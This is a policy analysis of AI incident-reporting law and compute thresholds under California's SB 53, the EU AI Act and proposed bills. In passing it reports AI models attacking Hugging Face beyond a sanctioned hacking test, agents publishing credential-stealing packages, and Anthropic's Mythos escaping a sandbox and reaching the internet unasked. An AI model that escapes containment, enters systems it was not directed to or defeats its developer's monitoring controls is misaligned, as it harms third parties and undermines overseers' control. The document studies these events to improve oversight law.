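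### The European duty

OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. On its face, however, the European definition doesn't fit the incident much better than California's does.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

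- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as medical devices, and didn't revise it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

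The Commission has filled the gap with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report when a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these duties, so a sensible company will take both into account.

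The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the AI Office a firmer basis for applying the Act, because OpenAI released it on July 9, while the incident was under way. The word "indirectly" helps to bring in the internal model, since a report on Sol's part in the incident would make little sense without it. If only the internal model had escaped, OpenAI could have reasonably argued that it had no duty to report the incident.

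The EU duty is a standard that officials have made more precise through guidance. It covered an event that California's law missed, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The company may have had good reasons for treating these cases differently, but an outsider can't find them in the text of the Act.

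### A clause that would have applied

A redraft of California's duty has to remove the harm requirement and stop depending on the training compute of the particular model:

> A frontier developer shall report to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering it, any incident in which one of its foundation models, released or not:
>
> (1) enters someone else's computer system without the owner's permission, when nobody directed it to that system; or
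>
> (2) defeats a control that the developer uses to confine or monitor it.
>
> Paragraph (2) does not apply to conduct that the developer requested in a test and that stayed within the test.

The Hugging Face attack meets the conditions in both paragraphs. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they didn't stay within the test. The redraft still uses the compute threshold to decide which developers must report, but the duty covers all of those developers' models. The Institute for Law & AI recommends the same change, so that the duty remains effective as training becomes more efficient.

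Both paragraphs describe observable events, so nobody has to decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company's lawyers could argue about that question until the deadline has passed.

The table shows how the different wordings would apply to five events, the last two of which are invented. No authority has ruled on RubyGems or the invented events, so those entries are interpretations of the texts.

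| Event | SB 53 | EU Act alone | EU Act with guidelines and code | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | No, according to the state | Probably not | Probably, and OpenAI reported it | Yes |
| The RubyGems packages | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable; OpenAI didn't report it | Only if the agents entered an account or defeated a control |
| The breach of the Australian health portal | Not without injury or enormous damage | Possibly, if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or breached rights under EU law | Arguable | Yes, if nobody directed the model there |
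| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not | Yes, if serious | No |
| A model escapes from a test because a researcher asked it to, and goes no further | No | No | Probably not | No |

The redraft needs another paragraph to cover the fourth event, because the thief is a person and the redraft describes a model entering a system. The Institute would make theft of unreleased weights reportable as soon as it happens.

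An incident in April 2026 shows how the exception for tests would work. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then also found a way to the wider internet, which it hadn't been asked to do. Anthropic would have had to report only the internet access, because the researcher had asked for the escape.

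Paragraph (2) would also catch many trivial events. For example, a coding agent that changes a file it was only supposed to read has defeated a control. If a developer runs 20 million agent sessions a month and something like this happens in one of every 200,000, it would have to file 1,200 reports a year. At five hours each, those would take 6,000 hours, or a little over three people's full-time work. OpenAI can afford that, but the larger problem is that the Office of Emergency Services would have to pick out another incident like the Hugging Face one from several companies' reports of trivial file changes.

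It would be better to require individual reports only when a model enters an outside system or escapes from an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. Developers could report the number of other failures, with a few examples, in the regular summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers already send the state.

Paragraph (1) doesn't cover attacks that criminals direct a model to carry out. If it did, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to report every hack that involved its model. The redraft also doesn't cover Cedar's small distilled model, because Cedar isn't a frontier developer.

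The word "discovering" creates another problem, since a company that doesn't look for incidents won't discover any. OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, and in July Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The "reasonable grounds" test in New York and Illinois is harder to avoid. The Institute would add a duty to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures". Writing that duty as a standard is sensible because the best way of detecting incidents will change much faster than the list of incidents worth reporting.

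Under SB 53, an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to follow up, even if it learns a month later that its first account was wrong. The Institute would let the state order further investigation and require developers to keep the evidence for five years. Requiring amended reports would be simpler, since the law already permits them.

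### What the first year shows about self-written frameworks

SB 53 relies on companies to write most of their own duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that AI companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The study, written a year after the law passed to help California put this approach into practice, lists how detailed the companies' frameworks should be among the choices still to make. It also says California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

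So far the state has mostly trusted developers to comply with SB 53 rather than verifying that they do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this, because enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance.

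OpenAI might still have broken the law in another way in the Hugging Face incident. A large developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI didn't take precautions it had promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the company owed no incident report. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, can't settle this because they studied only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation, which may be the first proper test of the duty to follow a framework.

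An earlier dispute shows how hard such a case could be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

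OpenAI's reading may be right, but it is awkward for a company to write its own legal duty and then announce its meaning alongside the product in question. Contract law partly addresses this problem, because courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would take a single sentence. Companies might respond by promising less, but readers would know what they had promised.

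*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments? (2026)* is more optimistic, arguing that developers have only weak incentives to mislead people about their internal models because published reports create a written record that regulators can use against them later. This is a good argument about outright lies, but it is less reassuring about promises that are too vague to be false or that change before anyone relies on them.

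AI companies often change the commitments in their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across 12 revisions. For each change that altered what a company had committed to do, the study checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it. The accounts clearly identified about 36% of these changes, hinted at 34% and omitted 30%. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

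These figures include revisions from before SB 53, so they don't measure the law's effect. AI models did most of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, although repeated runs mostly agreed. The general direction is probably right. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances.

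SB 53 requires a company that modifies its framework to justify the change, but the company can comply with a paragraph about learning from experience that doesn't list what it changed. Zhu also found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old texts. Anthropic does better with its main safety policy, for which it has published marked-up copies of every recent revision. Zhu traced only one of these revisions in full. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the accompanying summaries didn't clearly identify two of them.

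California could require marked-up copies like these, along with a complete list of the changes:

> A developer that modifies its framework shall publish a marked-up copy, list each commitment it has added, strengthened, weakened or removed, give its reason for each change, and keep every earlier version public.

This would take very little work, because software can produce the marked-up copy in seconds and the company presumably knows why it made the changes. It wouldn't stop a company from weakening its framework, but it would let the attorney general establish exactly which promises were in force on the day of an incident, which a court would need to know first.

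## Who should move the line, and how quickly

Because training methods keep improving, somebody will have to change any fixed compute threshold repeatedly. A drafter can leave that to the legislature, give an agency the power to do it, or require regular reviews that end in a recommendation. The law can also tie the threshold by formula to the largest training run, or make the definition expire on a fixed date.

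Amendment by the legislature has the strongest check against abuse because elected members must vote for a published text. It can also be quick. The European Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from July 8, less than eight months later. The institutions hurried because they wanted to postpone obligations due to start that August. Without such a deadline, a legislature can leave an outdated number in place for years. Developers usually have advance notice of a bill, although New York changed its test for a large developer after passing the law.

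### The Commission's power over the European threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend it. A delegated act changes or adds to non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. A new threshold could therefore apply within three to six months of the Commission adopting it.

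People began pressing the Commission to use this power before the duties for the most capable models had started. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to reduce the burden on local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, proposed a threshold of 10^26.

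The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note. The Commission hadn't committed to a change by April, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The figure was still the same in late July. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and the simplification became law first.

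The delay came before the formal procedure began, and Article 51(3) sets no deadline for that stage. Legislators could add one, as they did for a different problem in the 2026 amendment, which gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the AI Act and product-safety laws.

One respectable reason to hesitate is that people disagree about which way the threshold should move. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give reasons for both directions in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff is a reason to raise it. Society's adaptation is another reason to raise it, because a capability that was dangerous when new may matter less once defenders have it too.

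According to the study, thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It recommended a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year. The higher threshold is attractive because the Commission has few staff to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning put the number of public models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025, and their median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 implies roughly 37 new models a year, or about one for each member of the unit.

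But Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving. They put the growth in compute at four- to fivefold a year and warned that faster algorithmic progress could force regulators to lower the threshold instead. Their assumption holds if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but has already failed if the rate is sixfold.

Anthropic wants the American threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25. If both campaigns succeeded, Europe and the United States would roughly swap thresholds. Giving an agency the power to amend the threshold doesn't settle this kind of dispute, so the legislature should state whether the threshold is meant to track the few leading models or a fixed level of danger.

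The Commission can also designate a single model without changing the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 operations, because the model could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Act's scientific panel until its own enforcement powers began.

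Designating a model disrupts only its developer's plans, but the developer can't calculate in advance whether it will happen. More detailed criteria would make designation easier to predict, but the Commission has given them low priority this year, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still designate a model using the general factors already in the Act, so the lack of detailed criteria mainly leaves developers unsure how it will apply those factors.

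### What American law allows an agency to do

An American agency that wants to change a definition usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, then wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. Getting to the final rule can take anywhere from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule on AI chip exports in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute.

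An agency may need the power to change what a threshold measures as well as the number. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration raised the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped working, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency that could adjust only the number of training operations would have the same problem if training compute stopped being a good indicator of a model's capability.

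Giving an agency wider power runs into three legal doctrines, which the Institute's analysis describes:

- **Deference.** Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), so an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge.
- **Major questions.** Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authorisation from Congress for a power of great economic or political significance.
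- **Nondelegation.** Congress can't hand over its power to legislate, so it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The last of these is the easiest to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935. The Institute warned that the Court might adopt a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the justices kept the existing one.

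*Loper Bright* could matter more. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. By 2026, that performance would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10^24 if it improved sixfold. If the agency published the lower figure, a company whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations could argue in court for the higher one. The judge could prefer the company's estimate unless Congress had explicitly told the agency to choose.

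The major questions doctrine is a greater danger when an agency changes the measure. The Institute imagines a statute that lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". In its example, the department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after somebody invents powerful AI that needs little compute. A court hostile to regulation might decide that Congress never clearly approved a licensing system based on such a test. SB 1047's final version would have been safer from this challenge but less useful, since it let a state agency change only the amounts of compute.

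Congress can avoid most of these problems by saying plainly what the agency may change and why:

> The agency may by rule raise or lower the number of operations by up to a factor of ten a year, or replace it with a measure of capability, so that the definition still covers the models most able to cause the harms listed in this Act. A change takes effect six months after publication.

The express power to replace the measure answers the objections about deference and major questions, and the stated purpose supplies the intelligible principle. The limit of ten prevents an official from suddenly covering every start-up or exempting every large company, at least while compute is the measure. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months, so six months' notice would protect almost any run already under way. Congress could still overturn the rule with an ordinary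 law.

These doctrines restrict federal agencies. State courts apply their own constitutions to state agencies, so the federal cases don't explain why California took away its attorney general's power to amend.

### California's yearly review

California kept a duty to advise. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on three definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The department sends its report to the Legislature, which doesn't have to respond. California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for the duty.

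A review like this leaves almost no room for abuse, since the department can't impose or remove duties. It also gives developers plenty of warning. Its weakness is that nothing changes unless legislators amend the law, which they could do without a review. At most, it can give them evidence and make their inaction more visible.

The department's three criteria (early determination, simplicity and outside verification) favour measures of what goes into a model over measures of what it can do:

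| Possible trigger | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes, once the state settles the counting rules | Partly, from cloud companies' records |
| A test for a dangerous ability | No | No | Only with access to the model |
| A public capability index | No | Fairly, but with a margin of error | Yes, after release |
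| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | Fairly | Partly, from audited accounts |

On these criteria alone, the department would keep the compute threshold or recommend a spending test for developers. But the statute also asks for a definition that applies to models at the frontier, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the present one. The department only has to "take into account" the three criteria, and it should aim for early and simple determinations "if possible". It could therefore recommend a capability-based addition:

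> "Frontier model" also includes any model that the department lists by name because it performs as well as models above the threshold.

A published list is easy for anyone to check. It falls short only on early determination, because the department can't list a model that doesn't exist yet. The Legislature would have to authorize the department to make such a list, which would restore some of the discretion the Legislature removed in 2025.

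The department must also consider federal law and align with any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of California's statute. If Congress adopted 10^26, the department would have a reason to keep that number even if the state's own review might otherwise reject it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide which companies to cover, among other choices, at the start of implementation, and warn that these choices will shape how the state manages risks for years.

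The timetable is slow for a fast-moving subject. The California Department of Technology said it would review only public input received before June 1, 2026. Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute six months after that deadline. The department can still use the disclosure, since the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but other companies and researchers could not respond to it through the consultation. If the Legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition will normally take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after public input closed. Legislators could make it take effect immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

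### A threshold that moves by formula

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If a later model took 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 without a vote or a new rule. Kumar and Manning expected such a threshold to cover a fairly steady number of new models each year (6 to 35, in their 90% range), which suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff.

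Erben and colleagues object that developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold, which seems a little overstated. The threshold depends on the largest training run so far, so it can only rise, and a developer that starts training below it will stay below it unless it uses more compute than planned. It would be harder for developers to find out where the threshold is, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

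The risk of strategic disclosure that the study describes is more serious. Suppose the company with the largest run reports 3 × 10^27 operations when it used 10^27. The threshold triples, and the law no longer covers the company's other models, which used 2 × 10^26. Developers can abuse the formula even though officials can't, so the regulator would have to check the largest run against hardware records.

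The formula also moves the threshold in the wrong direction if the law is meant to cover a particular danger. Suppose the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year while efficiency improves sixfold. After two years, the threshold has risen from 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations, but a capability that took 10^26 at the start now takes 2.8 × 10^24, so the threshold is more than 700 times too high to cover it. The formula is also poor at identifying the frontier today. A tenth of 10^27 is 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stay under that.

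A formula could follow the calendar instead:

> The threshold is 10^26 operations in 2027 and falls to a third of its previous level each January.

The threshold would fall by a factor of three each year, to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. Developers would know every figure years ahead and couldn't influence any of them. The threshold would still become outdated if efficiency improved faster than threefold a year, though much more slowly than a fixed number would. If progress slowed, the threshold would start to cover models that nobody needs to worry about, so an agency would need the power to pause the reductions. The advantage is that the law would roughly keep up with progress without anyone having to update it.

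### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the legislature to revisit the subject. The draft Great American AI Act would displace state laws on the development of AI models for three years after enactment, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress did nothing after that, the states could enforce their own laws again.

The European and SB 1047 designs both avoid a gap in coverage when nobody acts, but they put little pressure on anyone to update the threshold. The Commission's power to amend the European threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. SB 1047 would have replaced its first compute threshold in 2027 with one set by an agency, but would have kept the first if the agency missed the date.

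If a definition expires with no replacement, the duties that depend on it expire too. Opponents of the law then only have to block a vote, which is easier than winning one. Developers can't tell whether a model they are planning will be subject to any duties by the time they release it. A better clause would name a fallback, such as a threshold of 10^25 if legislators haven't agreed on a new definition by the expiry date. Companies that dislike the lower number would then have a reason to help write a better one. Legislators would still have a check on the agency, and developers would at least know both possible outcomes.

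### How far the threshold drifts in the meantime

While a procedure runs, training methods keep improving. The table shows by what factor the compute needed for a given capability would fall during each delay, at the two rates of progress used above:

| Procedure | Time | Fall at a threefold yearly rate | Fall at a sixfold yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, objection period only | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
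| EU legislature, from proposal to adoption in 2025–26 | Under 8 months | 2 | 3 |
| EU threshold, from the calls of July 2025 to the unchanged text of July 2026 | 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| California, from the close of public input to an ordinary amendment | 19 months | 6 | 17 |
| A US federal rule that takes two years | 24 months | 9 | 36 |
| A definition that expires after three years | 36 months | 27 | 216 |
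| A formula tied to the largest run | No delay | Never corrected | Never corrected |

The Commission could have changed its threshold faster than any legislature in the table, but it left that power unused for longer than the EU's legislators took to amend the whole Act. A power to amend therefore needs a deadline by which the agency must either change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

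Legislators can also allow for the delay between amendments when they choose the threshold. Suppose California wants to keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, and expects its next amendment in 19 months. It should set the threshold at about 1.8 × 10^25 if it expects the operations needed to fall threefold a year, or 5.9 × 10^24 if it expects them to fall sixfold. Either threshold would also cover older models that are no longer impressive, such as Gemini Ultra from 2023, which Kumar and Manning list at 5 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues suggest a condition based on when a model was developed, which would exclude such models.

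### Acting without a statutory definition

Congress hasn't defined a frontier model in any statute. In June 2026, the Trump administration acted without a statutory definition, issuing an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On June 12, the U.S. government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

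Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos again, and OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). OpenAI had limited its release at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

The government cited national security as its reason for the controls, and the department ended them after reviewing those concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). There is a reasonable case for such a power. If officials believe that foreign users are about to get dangerous help from a model, they can't wait months for public comments, and they can't use a compute threshold to identify which model is dangerous. Officials could also impose export controls immediately,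 because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual comment procedure and from most court review.

Critics object that nobody outside the government could tell what had triggered the controls. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says that the department never explained the controls. Another developer therefore couldn't work out whether its next model would face the same controls, or what it could change to avoid them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary arrangement had become a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

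The objection is persuasive even if the danger was real. Secrecy may justify withholding technical details from the public, but it is a weak reason for not telling the developer what the problem is. A federal statute could keep the speed and require an explanation:

> The Secretary may suspend access to a frontier model for up to 30 days, after giving the developer written findings that identify the dangerous capability and the evidence for it. Only a court may extend the suspension.

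An expiry date works better for a suspension than for a definition, because the developer's ordinary duties remain in place when a suspension lapses. The June controls would have fitted within the 30 days. The clause would also need a definition of "frontier model" that includes capable models below 10^26. Otherwise, the Secretary would have a reason to return to export controls for the models the definition missed.

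## Whether a minimal law is enough, and whether it stays minimal

SB 53 gives California no power to suspend a model, and most sceptics who accept the law's duties would probably object to that power. On December 7, 2026, about fourteen months after Newsom signed the law, California legislators introduced one bill that would add the power and another that would limit how much computing the largest companies can use for AI research. Some critics of a minimal law had warned that it would do too little, and others that it would grow.

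### Too weak, or a first step

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. Under a disclosure law, a company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and can weaken them later if it publishes a reason. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

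Publicity could still push companies to do better if customers or investors punished them for a poor framework, but competition works against this. At the launch of one of the December bills, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies under pressure from rivals were not adopting existing safety practices (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

The opposite worry is that a small law makes a large one easier to pass. Once a statute has definitions and an agency receives reports, the next bill only has to change the numbers and add duties. Ball supports disclosure but concedes that it can turn into heavy regulation.

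David Sacks adds that such laws favour incumbents. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning that leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Compliance also has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million spends 20%.

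### What SB 53 produced in its first year

The most important evidence of 2026 did not come from required disclosures, even though the case for starting with disclosure was that it would produce evidence for later decisions. California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, and the public learned about it from the companies and outside investigators. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from voluntary reporting.

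The law's first official results, a state summary of incident reports, are due on January 1, 2027. The proposal to expand the law came 25 days before that, and supporters of a minimal law can fairly complain that legislators didn't wait for the results. But the summary covers incidents that qualify under SB 53, so it would presumably leave out the Hugging Face attack, and legislators might not have learned much by waiting.

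This is more an argument against the definition of an incident than against disclosure itself, because a broader definition would have covered the attack without adding safety standards or a licence.

OpenAI also had duties outside SB 53. White reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued the company, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing. If he wins, the case for new standards becomes somewhat weaker, because a court will have shown that it can enforce reasonable precautions, though only after the attack.

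### California's November report

Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and his administration published the result on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that:

- the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- independent organisations test models during training, development and deployment;
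- companies report more incidents and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models, which the state could order in an emergency;
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The first recommendation reverses the central choice in SB 53, which leaves each company to write its own safety framework. The governor's office cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments and the federal government's failure to create any meaningful oversight as reasons for the change.

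California had already gone slightly beyond disclosure. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. These two laws are what California has added since SB 53, and the rest is still only proposed. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the December package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

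### AB 1: a stronger version of SB 53

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would amend and rename SB 53. The compute threshold in this table comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both bills. Most of the other AB 1 entries come from Bauer-Kahan's office.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
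| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators embedded in large developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |

AB 1 would also treat RSI as a catastrophic risk and make developers assess their frontier models before using them internally. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release.

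The spending test closes the gap that let a rich laboratory with nothing on sale avoid the main duties. But its threshold is far below the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, and the lower compute threshold brings in small companies. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million. Sacks's complaint is much stronger here than it was against SB 53, because a start-up that spends slightly more than that would apparently have to report incidents within 24 hours, and so would need staff available at weekends.

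The state could meet most of it by giving smaller developers 72 hours unless lives are at risk. Only large developers would have embedded evaluators anyway, and those are probably the most expensive part of the bill.

### SB 27: limits on AI research

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how fast the leading companies improve their models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms deserve particular attention.

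The main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories.

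From April 1, 2027, these companies could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research and development. They would also have to wait a fixed period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate that research. During the delay they could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

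Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill under which companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits or require a minimum share of compute for safety, but only after making findings and considering less burdensome options.

The April date is ambitious, because the bill would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect before January 2028.

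The spending test, the cap and the delay all depend on the definition of "frontier AI R&D". Lifland and colleagues write that it includes training, experiments and running AI agents, but much of the work inside an AI company is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer speeds up the software that answers customers' questions, and the company also uses that software to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The change then makes research cheaper too. Similarly, a new method of scoring answers for honesty might begin as safety work and later be used to train a more capable model.

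How a company classifies its compute could decide whether it complies. Suppose the cap on research is 40% of compute, and a company uses 45% for research, 45% for customers and 10% for safety. If it reclassifies 5 percentage points of research as safety work, it meets the cap without changing anything it does.

A developer could also change how it measures compute, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose a method. Suppose a company uses equal numbers of chips for research and for serving customers. If the chips serving customers perform twice as many operations a second, research accounts for only a third of total operations. The bill would require independent verification of the monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

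The spending test has a similar weakness because it counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. A company that spends $900 million on those and $500 million on smaller models would stay below the $1 billion threshold.

Lifland and colleagues mainly object that the limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. They think a new model just under that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that companies could use after a delay of several months.

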